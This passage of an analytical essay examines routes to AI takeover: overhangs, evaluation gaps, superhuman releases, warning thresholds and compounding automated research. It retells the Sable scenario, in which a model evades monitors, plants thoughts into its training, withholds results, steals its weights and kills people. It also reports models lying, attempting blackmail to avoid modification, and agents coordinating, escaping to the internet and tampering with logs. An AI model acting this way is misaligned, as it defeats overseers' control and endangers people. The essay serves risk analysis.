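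Byrnes later looked for evidence in the history of language models, reasoning that if a field quickly gets close to the best it can do with one approach, a new approach should mature quickly too. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm had improved training efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, apart from the Transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers balanced model size against data. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 but cost $73 to train instead of about $43,000. He suggests that this roughly 600-fold saving could consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering optimisations and 8 from better data. Byrnes acknowledges that he has no experience of training language models and that the analogy is weak evidence.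 Even if a field has had few large improvements since its last breakthrough, that may not mean the next one will mature quickly.

Others doubt that the brain has an ingredient that current AI lacks. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) addresses the common claim that a teenager learns to drive in 30 hours while a self-driving car needs vastly more data. It argues that the teenager has already had nearly two decades of general training. *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* argues that brains are already close to efficient and that intelligence grows smoothly with computing power. A commenter objected that the same reasoning would seem to rule out the gap between chimpanzees and humans. This is a serious problem for any general argument against jumps in intelligence.

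Events since 2025 have weakened one of Byrnes's supporting claims, that language models would remain ordinary productivity tools like programming software. METR's estimate that AI was responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration by October 2026 is hard to reconcile with that. The estimate makes it more likely that language models will help discover whatever comes next, though it doesn't show that they will reach superintelligence themselves. If they do help, the jump would be partly a product of automated research. Byrnes says he is not sure this would matter, because the dangerous period begins after the discovery.

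In 2025, Greenblatt put the chance of an extreme version of the scenario at about 3%. In this version, a team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before a larger group has built powerful AI. He gave about 10% to the broader possibility of a sudden jump, worth at least two years of normal progress, before AI research is fully automated. The second figure is more relevant to takeover, because a jump could surprise people even if it came from a large group.

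Nobody knows when a new approach might appear. Byrnes guessed 5 to 25 years. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Transformers are nine years old, so the rule gives a median wait of nine more years for an equally important successor. In a simple form of the rule, the chance of having no successor after *t* more years is 9 ÷ (9 + *t*), so the chance of one within three years is 25%. For an advance as large as deep learning, the essay gives a 25% chance within five years. Each estimate rests on a single example, so neither deserves much confidence, but they are a reason not to assume that the current approach will last.

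### Ability left unused in trained models

Gains can also come from using an existing model differently. A user can give it better instructions or tools such as a web browser, and a developer can fine-tune it (train it a little further on selected examples). Agent software, often called a scaffold or harness, calls the model many times, stores notes between calls and lets the model act on the results.

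Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to compare such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They compared models that used a technique with unaided ones, then converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20.

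| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Agent software (LATS) | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
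| Learning from human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, 1% would be $500,000, which many more organisations could afford. But Davidson and colleagues stress that these gains are on particular tests, so a model that has learned to use a calculator is not 20 times better at everything. They relied on others' published results, which often gave only a lower bound, and didn't know how far the gains would add up when combined. Multiplying them could badly overstate the total. In the experiments that Forethought discusses, a set of small changes to the Transformer should have produced a 3.5-fold gain if their separate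 effects multiplied, but together they produced only a 1.3-fold gain.

Developers now routinely use nearly all of these techniques, so the table mostly describes an overhang that no longer exists. It is still a useful record of how much unused ability the models of 2023 had at release.

Some improvements made after training give a model new abilities rather than drawing on ones it already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" for making a model more reliable at things it could already do, and "creation" for extending what it can do. An agent harness, the software around a model, complicates this distinction because it can extend what the whole system can do without changing the model. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a model trained on records of a harness at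 work performed significantly worse than the harness.

The paper also gives a mathematical reason. Suppose the task is to find whether a route exists between two places in a large network. The harness keeps track of the places visited, so each call to the model only has to look up the next link. A model that has to answer in a single pass performs a fixed number of steps. Under a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, such a model can't solve every problem of this kind, however well it has learned from the harness. A larger model, an easier task or a longer chain of written reasoning can narrow the gap. Some of what an AI system can do therefore depends on the software around the model, and testing the model alone won't reveal it.

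### How much more computing at run time adds

The best recent measurements are of run-time computing, the amount of work a model may do on a task before it has to stop. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with far larger limits than evaluators normally use. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, let each model summarise its earlier work when it ran out of space and submit up to 999 answers. In some runs, they told the model whether each answer was right. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual limit to the study's limit.

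| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

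Scores on the two software tests rose little, partly because evaluators already use generous limits for them. But HealthBench scores barely rose even with over 600 times as many tokens, so extra computing evidently does little for some kinds of task, at least with these simple methods. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, and the gains on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models.

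Hacking is the most worrying case. On 71 security challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the study didn't measure their full ability. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving. Testing with a fixed token limit can therefore understate newer models' ability more than older ones', and make progress look slower than it is.

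McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the submitted answers was correct. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most tests. The higher figures therefore apply best to tasks where someone can tell which answer is right. That is often true of hacking, since an attacker can see whether an attack has worked.

Run-time computing also connects the two kinds of overhang, because a developer whose running costs fall can either run more copies of the system or have it reason longer on each task. Longer reasoning would be better if the system is slightly too weak for some crucial step, such as breaking into a well-protected network, and more copies would be better if it is already good enough.

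### Test results and safety buffers

A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the evaluators gave it poor instructions, left out tools it needed or set too tight a limit. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about the test set-up if it doesn't describe how testers drew those capabilities out. The problem is worse for a model whose weights are public, because anyone can add better tools years later and the developer can't withdraw the model.

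Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, in which developers introduce safeguards before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Google's alert thresholds work in a similar way. This approach relies on developers being able to estimate how much later techniques will improve a model. Suppose a developer expects those techniques to help as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, at most, and so introduces safeguards at one fifth of the dangerous level. A model at one tenth of the dangerous level would need no safeguards. If someone then finds a technique with a 20-fold gain on the dangerous task, the same model reaches twice the dangerous level without a new training run.

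*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) provides a partial check for unused ability by estimating the performance that the best-developed models reach with a given amount of training compute. It finds that compute predicts this ceiling more reliably than it predicts the accuracy of models that have had only their main training. If a model scores far below the ceiling for its compute, its evaluators have probably missed some of its ability. But the ceiling reflects only existing techniques, so evaluators can't use it to predict how much a new one will add.

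Some developers' policies deal with this better than others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 25% for how it accounts for later enhancements. The review praised the developer for recognising that automated AI research might produce unexpected enhancements, but called for more detail on how this affected its assessments, especially for reasoning models, which often improve with more computing power.

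### Whether a pause builds up an overhang

A common objection to pausing AI development is that a pause would create a hardware overhang. Suppose developers stop training larger models for two years while their stock of computing power keeps growing fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. When the pause ends, they have 16 times as much computing power and can make a jump in one step that would otherwise have taken two years. People would have less time to learn from the models in between.

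The step would be larger, but the most dangerous systems would arrive no sooner than without a pause, and most likely later. After the pause, developers would have no more computing power than if they had never stopped, and probably worse algorithms. The objection is therefore stronger if people learn to control AI mainly by working with gradually better models than if they can use the two years to prepare in other ways. A pause might also slow the growth in hardware, since developers would have less reason to buy chips. Short pauses hardly matter in either case, because at fourfold yearly growth, a developer's computing power grows by only about 5% during a two-week pause like OpenAI's in 2026.

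The effect of a pause depends on what it restricts. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the cap after three years would match an initial run with 27 times as much compute, slightly more than GPT-4's training used. For that reason, the proposal would also restrict research on algorithms.

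Forethought thinks a cap on its own would work better than this suggests, because most past improvements in algorithms depended on growing compute. By one estimate, algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025, but would have become only 155 times more efficient if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7. At the slower rate, three years of progress would make a capped run about 7 times more efficient. But the estimate comes from much smaller training runs, and nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from a single invention, the Transformer.

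Developers can still make progress with limited hardware. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model whose developer couldn't buy the best chips because of US export controls. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at large scale, which fits Forethought's argument.

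The opposite policy, letting compute grow while holding back research on algorithms, looks much riskier. The AI 2040 plan would raise the largest training runs from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. A million times more compute would make undiscovered algorithms more powerful and easier to find, so this plan would come closer to creating the overhang in the 2012 scenario than a training cap would.

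If Byrnes is right, neither policy would do much about the system he fears. He estimates that training it would take a fiftieth of the compute the proposed cap allows, and the research leading to it consists of small, openly published experiments. He would still prefer such systems to arrive later. But he worries that campaigns against language models help researchers trying to replace them with something more powerful, because those researchers can present their work as the safer alternative.

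## Release of a system that is already superhuman

A takeover could also begin with an ordinary product launch. Engineers train a larger model by familiar methods, with little help from AI, and it turns out to be better than any person at the skills a takeover requires, such as hacking, persuasion and long-range planning. The company gives it broad access before anyone has measured those skills. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a detailed story of this kind in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

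This requires the new model to be far more capable than the last one, which would otherwise have caused alarm. It also requires testing to lag behind use, as it already does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes running a model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fitting a curve that relates its success rate to the time a skilled person needs. This typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR published its result for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, a month after selected organisations started using the model, and the result was for an earlier version. METR still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which were already public.

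METR also warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a model far beyond that point would be hard to distinguish from one just past it. Anthropic reported a similar problem in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company said it was less confident than before in its judgement about the pace of research because its best internal benchmarks were barely keeping up with its models.

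### What people could still undo

While a model runs only inside the company that trained it, the company can log its work and switch it off. But outsiders may not know it exists, and disclosure rules only partly cover such models. SiliconANGLE reports that in August 2026 Anthropic revealed two unreleased models more capable than Mythos 5. Its staff "heavily used" the stronger one, Model 2, to write software and generate training data, so it was helping to make its successors before the public had heard of it. An unreleased model can also cause harm outside the company. In June, Anthropic had disclosed that three of its models, one of them unreleased, carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

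Public release exposes a model to millions of people, some of whom will find problems that its developer missed. The developer still holds the weights and can restrict or withdraw the model, but by then many copies are running. The companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025, shortly after its release. The site argues that once AI became able to take over with a million copies, a million copies would soon exist.

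A staged release gives people more time. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair flaws. Two months later it released Claude Fable 5, which, according to ProPakistani, it described as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use.

Nobody can recall a model once its weights have leaked or its developer has published them. Anyone with enough chips can strip out the safeguards and run it unmonitored. If the weights are stolen, the last good chance to react is while they are being copied. The stolen model in Yudkowsky and Soares's story is eight terabytes, which would take about 18 hours to send at one gigabit per second. If the company capped outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take 74 days, but a capable model might find a way around the cap.

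### The story of Sable

In the book, a fictional company called Galvanic has just finished training Sable, a reasoning model. Sable has long-term memory, reasons in lists of numbers instead of words, and performs better when it runs on more machines at once. Galvanic runs it for 16 hours on 200,000 chips to work on hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis.

SuperSummary's chapter-by-chapter guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes what happens that night. Sable devotes about 13,000 parallel lines of thought to the mathematics and uses the rest to gain knowledge and improve how it thinks. After an hour its reasoning has changed so much that Galvanic's monitors can no longer recognise thoughts of escape. Galvanic will soon train Sable further on the night's successful reasoning, so Sable repeats certain thoughts while solving problems to have the training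 build them into every later copy. It proves several modest theorems but withholds a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because it would attract too much attention.

The rest of the story covers about three years. The table marks which steps need AI-led research.

| Step | Does it need AI-led research? |
|---|---|
| Galvanic trains Sable and runs it on 200,000 chips | No |
| Sable improves its own thinking overnight | Partly: it becomes more capable without building a new model |
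| Sable plants thoughts for the next round of training to reinforce | Partly: it shapes its successors' aims more than their abilities |
| Galvanic releases Sable to companies, and the copies steal its weights and obtain 2,000 chips | No |
| Sable tries to build a smarter successor | Yes, but it fails |
| Sable secretly replaces Sable-mini, the version meant for the public, with its own design | Yes |
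| The copies earn money, manipulate people, gain access to laboratories and sabotage rival AI projects | No |
| Sable builds a specialist in biomedicine, which designs a virus | Yes |
| The virus causes cancers that kill a tenth of humanity within six months, and AI and robots take over the work | No |
| Sable comes to understand its own workings and improves itself again and again | Yes, the full loop |

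Sable's first attempt at self-improvement fails because further training would change its goals, and it isn't yet intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand. It doesn't succeed until three years after leaving the laboratory, when it has already taken control from people and the dwindling human population is working alongside its robots. Self-improvement then gives Sable the molecular machines and fusion reactors that kill the remaining people.

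The two other research steps are easier to replace than they look. Galvanic always makes a smaller version of its successful models, and one trained to imitate Sable might well have picked up the planted thoughts without tampering. The virus is harder to replace. Sable would have to design it without a specialist, find a biology model that people had built, or choose another weapon. If it could do none of these, it would still have money, influence and very many copies, but the story would no longer explain how people lose.

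The overnight run matters more to the plot. It isn't recursive self-improvement in the usual sense, because Sable doesn't build a successor, but it has some of the same effect, since Galvanic tests one system in the evening and has a more dangerous one by morning. Critics of the book object that Sable suddenly has abilities no earlier system had shown, and that a real company would have run it on fewer chips first and seen signs of trouble. A defender can correctly reply that some run has to be the first dangerous one, however gradually the company scales up. But if the company scaled up gradually, the previous run would have come close to being dangerous, and engineers would have had a chance to notice.

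A video version of the story keeps the outline but uses less exotic technology. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the video's Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, much like current models. It concludes that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a risky scenario. The video removes a technical breakthrough from the story, but it also adds a step in which Sable modifies itself by fine-tuning its own weights.

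Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they write that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and that it could plausibly have reached superintelligence at once. They present the details as illustrations and only the ending as a prediction. The story shows that a takeover without early self-improvement is coherent. How likely it is depends largely on how much more capable a new model can be than the previous one.

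### The jump to Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and gave Mythos Preview to its first outside users on 7 April. METR's 80% time horizon is stricter than its usual 50% one because a model has to succeed four times in five.

| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 14.5 hours at first, later about 12 | Over 16 hours (early version) |
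| 80% time horizon | About 1 hour | 3 hours 6 minutes (early version) |
| Anthropic's capability index | About 152 or 153 | About 161 |

The 14.5-hour figure had a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours, according to AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record*. METR corrected an error in its method in March, which accounts for the lower figure. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40% without the publicly available tasks.

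Nobody has published a METR result for the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic launched. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, by abstatisticalconsulting, uses the relationship between Anthropic's index and earlier time horizons to predict 33.8 hours at 50% and 4.6 hours at 80%. The 33.8-hour figure is within the original interval for Opus 4.6, but the models attempted largely the same tasks, so the difference between them is probably more certain than that interval would imply. The 80% horizons roughly tripled, and they are the better comparison because they are well below METR's ceiling.

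Hacking provides clearer evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks and found the launch version of Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The launch version completed one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. The early version had been very close to GPT-5.5, so testing an unfinished model can badly understate the capabilities of the released one.

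Mythos Preview's advance was mainly in exploiting flaws. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding them, because companies were also spending far more to look for them. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

#### A break in the trend, or a bigger model

Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that Anthropic had made about six months of progress in two. He considered four explanations:

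- a fluke, or Anthropic catching up with its competitors;
- an unusually large increase in training compute, which the company could not keep repeating;
- general skill at long tasks, which would keep bringing faster gains;
- AI making Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

Todd favoured the first two explanations. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested it was about five times as large. He doubted the last explanation because the estimate he trusted most was that AI had made researchers 1.6 times as productive, enough to speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

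The industry-wide figures fit the idea that Anthropic was catching up. On Epoch AI's public index, the best models' scores have risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, about two points below the line on its release date, and Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, about half a point above it. Mythos Preview has no score on the index. Anthropic's scores therefore jumped while the industry-wide trend continued at the same pace. But a general index can fail to show a leap in one skill, as seems to have happened with hacking.

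The compute explanation is less certain. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that training took about 10²⁷ operations, roughly in line with the long-run growth in training compute. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI, but it would not publish the details. The next model, Opus 4.7, was about one point above the company's old trend, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. That looks more like a step up to a larger class of model than an immediate change of pace. METR concluded that autumn that the pace had probably risen as well.

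Whichever explanation is right, people seem to have produced most of this jump themselves, which makes Mythos Preview the best real example of the first half of this route. A gain of about half a year is a serious surprise for anyone defending a computer network, but it is far smaller than the gap between Opus 4.6 and a system that could defeat humanity. A jump of that size would produce such a system only if the previous model were already close to that level.

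### Superhuman ability in one field

In mathematics, unreleased models have already surpassed human experts. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, in papers dated 4 December 2026. The proof-checking program Lean has confirmed the main result. OpenAI had already produced a result on the Navier–Stokes problem.

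These results show that a company can have a system better than every human expert in a field before the public can use it. They provide much less evidence about whether such a system could take over. A mathematician, or a program like Lean, can check a proof, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep one that works. Developers can also use these checks to train the model.

Hacking shares some of these advantages, and an attacker can also practise on copies of the target's software. Strong results in hacking are therefore less surprising, and the Mythos Preview figures are direct evidence of them. Persuasion gives slower and less certain feedback, because a person may pretend to agree, change their mind later or report the conversation. Strategy is even harder to practise, because opponents adapt and nobody can rerun a political crisis. Success in mathematics is some evidence of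 general reasoning ability that would help with persuasion and strategy, but not of how much it would help.

### Would weaker systems give warning?

Paul Christiano made the best-known case for gradual change in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of most things is easier to build, so if many people are trying, someone will build the worse version first. A slightly worse superintelligence would already transform the world. He therefore expected economic output to double over four years before it first doubled in one. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, which would be hard to overlook. On this view no single release has to be perfect, because developers can release flawed systems, watch them fail and correct the next ones.

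The history of technology mostly supports him, since sudden jumps are rare but possible. The *Discontinuous progress investigation* by the research group AI Impacts found ten cases in which some measure advanced all at once by more than a century's worth of earlier progress. The first nuclear weapons were among them, and Yudkowsky and Soares use the bombing of Hiroshima as an example of a technological leap.

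Steady progress can also have sudden effects. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 completely changes society, although the growth rate is the same. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* applies this idea to the story of Sable. It argues that the relevant question is whether an AI can outwit people, not how intelligent it is. Chess programs improved by about 50 rating points a year for 40 years, yet a grandmaster who expected to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% ten years later.

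The chess example can be checked. If a program's rating is *d* points above a player's, its expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Raising the program's score from 10% to 90% takes about 763 points. At 50 points a year, that is 15 years, which is somewhat longer than the post says and gives chess players plenty of time to notice. At 500 points a year, it would take 18 months. A jump worth half a year of progress would raise the score from 10% to 11% at the slower rate and to 32% at the faster one. So the argument depends on how fast AI is improving relative to the width of the range in which the contest is close. Nobody knows how wide that range is for a contest between an AI system and humanity.

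The change could be more abrupt if takeover requires several abilities and one of them arrives late. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* points out that the other abilities will have kept improving in the meantime. A model that is excellent at hacking and biology but cannot carry out a long plan might be fairly safe, while a successor that can carry one out might be dangerous. This weakens the gradualist case without overturning it, because people would have seen the hacking and biology abilities beforehand and could have restricted the model on those grounds alone.

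Whether they would do so is also disputed. *Will there be warning shots?*, another page on the book's website, argues that the warnings have already come. It cites a version of OpenAI's o1 that lied, schemed and tried to overwrite its successor's weights in a test, and models that tried blackmail to avoid being modified. According to the page, people sometimes said in 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI were caught lying to its creators or trying to escape.

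Laboratory incidents may be poor tests of this because they harm nobody. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* proposes that a useful warning must come early enough to act on, make a strong impression and happen quickly, since people tend to get used to slow changes. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was early and sudden but did little visible damage, and OpenAI resumed the training it had paused.

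Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is evidence on the other side. The company judged the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release and committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to help others secure their software. It could do this because it found the ability before giving the model broad access.

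## Whether automated AI research should be the main warning sign

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of what the model could do to computer networks, seven months before the company decided that its threshold for automated research had been met. Developers and governments still give automated research special attention. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that developers, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology all test for related abilities. Whether automated research deserves this attention depends partly on how much warning it would give of a takeover without self-improvement.

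### Which thresholds would warn of which route

The table compares five thresholds. For research automation, it uses Anthropic's two tests, a doubling in the pace of progress or the ability to replace the company's research staff. For cyber, it uses OpenAI's Critical level, and for self-replication, it uses the levels that developers have since dropped. It uses Google's tracked level for stealth and Anthropic's sabotage threshold for high-stakes misalignment.

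The danger begins when AI systems have both the ability and the access to take over. "Before" means a system would cross the threshold early enough for people to act. "During" means it would cross the threshold at about the time the danger begins, so any warning depends on prompt testing. "After" means it would cross the threshold too late or never.

| Route | Research automation | Cyber | Self-replication | Stealth | High-stakes misalignment |
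|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very many copies of a human-level system | Before | Before | Before | During | Before |
| Sudden gains from an overhang | After | During | During | After | Before if people already rely on the system, otherwise after |
| Release of an already superhuman system | After | Before | Before | During | During |

The top left cell is the easiest to dispute. A system that could do almost any remote job could also do research jobs, so it would pass Anthropic's replacement test. Developers already have the hardware to run millions of copies, but the copies would still need time to gain money, allies and access to important systems. This reasoning assumes that companies automate research before most other work. If they automated ordinary office work first, millions of copies could be in place before any research threshold was crossed.

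Stealth gets only a "During" in the same row because copies acting together may evade controls that would stop one copy. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an example. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on hacking tests, each isolated from the others. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and tried to tamper with the records of their own work. Tests of a single agent would probably have missed the coordination. The incident also makes experiments in which teams of agents cooperated badly less reassuring.

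If there is an overhang, the research threshold fails because a new algorithm makes capabilities jump instead of rising gradually. If human researchers found the algorithm, the jump would not count towards Anthropic's acceleration test even in retrospect, since the test requires automation to be a plausible cause. Tests of hacking or self-replication would reveal the new ability, but only if the developer repeated them after changing the algorithm or the software around the model. Stealth is harder to test for, because a system that became good at hiding between two assessments might deceive the people running the second one. A small team like the one Byrnes imagines may not have a safety framework, in which case none of these thresholds would help.

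For the release of a superhuman system, the cyber cell reads "Before" based on the case of Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability Anthropic discovered in time. In the story of Sable, the danger begins during an overnight run, before any testing, so the same cell would read "After". A superhuman system would also pass Anthropic's replacement test, but it takes much longer to show that a model could replace every researcher than to show that it can break into a network. The sabotage threshold depends on the model's access, which the company grants at about the moment the danger begins.

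A threshold that is crossed early is not always a useful warning sign. In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its framework's highest level for hacking. A later model could be far more dangerous and still have the same rating.

### How acceleration shortens preparation

On this comparison, automated AI research is a poor warning sign for two of the three routes. The main argument for making it the main warning sign is that faster research leaves less time to prepare for every other danger.

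Suppose that a model able to help design a dangerous virus is 24 months away at the normal pace, and that new vaccine factories take 18 months to build. If the pace doubles, the model arrives in 12 months, six months before the factories are ready. A test of biological ability would not reveal the faster pace, because today's model would get the same score either way.

The loss of time matters most where defence depends on physical work. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders of computer networks can both use AI, so they might speed up together. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them out one by one.

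Many AI researchers find this argument persuasive. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen described it as a risk that amplifies the others. One said, "It just speeds up other threat models." Seventeen feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

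How much time people would lose to prepare depends on whether the acceleration compounds. If AI progress doubled in speed and stayed there, the time left before each danger would halve. If each improvement made the next one come sooner, years of preparation could shrink to months.

### Whether the gains would compound

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in 2025 that compounding is plausible even with a fixed stock of chips. They compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort, and estimated that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. If research effort doubled every year, for example, each doubling of effort would have brought two doublings of efficiency, and the returns to research effort (r) would be about 2. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than effort, which would put r above 1.

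Later estimates are similar but very uncertain. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that gives central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. In two of them, the 90% interval extends below 1. Using averages of the central estimates, Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that once AI did all the research, each doubling of software efficiency would take 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today.

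These estimates come from years when developers were also buying far more chips, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from bigger experiments. That would make r look too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r look too low.

#### The need for experiments

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett give the main argument against compounding. They think a software explosion would be about as likely as not if research needed only thought. But researchers also need to run experiments, and more thinking may not make up for a shortage of chips. In AI, software efficiency and computing power for experiments have both grown about three- to fourfold a year, faster than in other areas of software, which suggests that the two are linked.

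Nobody has a good estimate of how easily labour can replace experiments in AI research. Erdil and Barnett therefore use one study of US manufacturing, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. With a value that low, they say, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

A standard formula shows why the elasticity matters so much. If labour and experiments have equal weight and the number of chips is fixed, even unlimited AI labour can speed up software progress by a factor of at most

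2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity and is below 1. The last column of the table assumes that software used to account for half of all AI progress, and that growth in training compute accounts for the rest and does not speed up.

| Elasticity (σ) | Maximum speedup in software | Maximum speedup overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 16.5 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

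The third row matches an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which gives a ceiling of about 30. The post treats calculations based on the wider economy as only weak evidence about AI research. That is reasonable, because running experiments on chips has little in common with running a factory, but it means neither side has a reliable number.

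Even with Erdil and Barnett's figure of 0.7, the overall pace of progress could triple for a while, which is more than Anthropic's threshold requires. The argument about lost time therefore doesn't depend on an explosion. Two years at triple the usual pace would bring four extra years of progress.

Erdil and Barnett also argued that earlier automation of research, including AI coding tools, had brought only marginal benefits. That was fair in 2025, but it no longer fits Anthropic. If AI caused 80% of the company's acceleration, as METR roughly estimated, it made overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. On the table's assumptions, software progress would then have to be about 2.2 times as fast, which is already above the ceiling for an elasticity of 0.5. METR's figures are too uncertain to rule out an elasticity of 0.5, but they make it less likely.

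#### Whether experiments have to grow

Compounding can fail even without a ceiling. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, considered a Cobb-Douglas function in which experiments have about two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third. This cuts the returns from extra labour by a factor of about three, to below 1. In Chan, Winter and colleagues' calculation, the same change would make each doubling of software efficiency take about 46% longer than the last, so efficiency would double two or three times in 17 months instead of nine.

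Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so developers can run more experiments on the same chips. Whether that helps depends on how large an experiment has to be.

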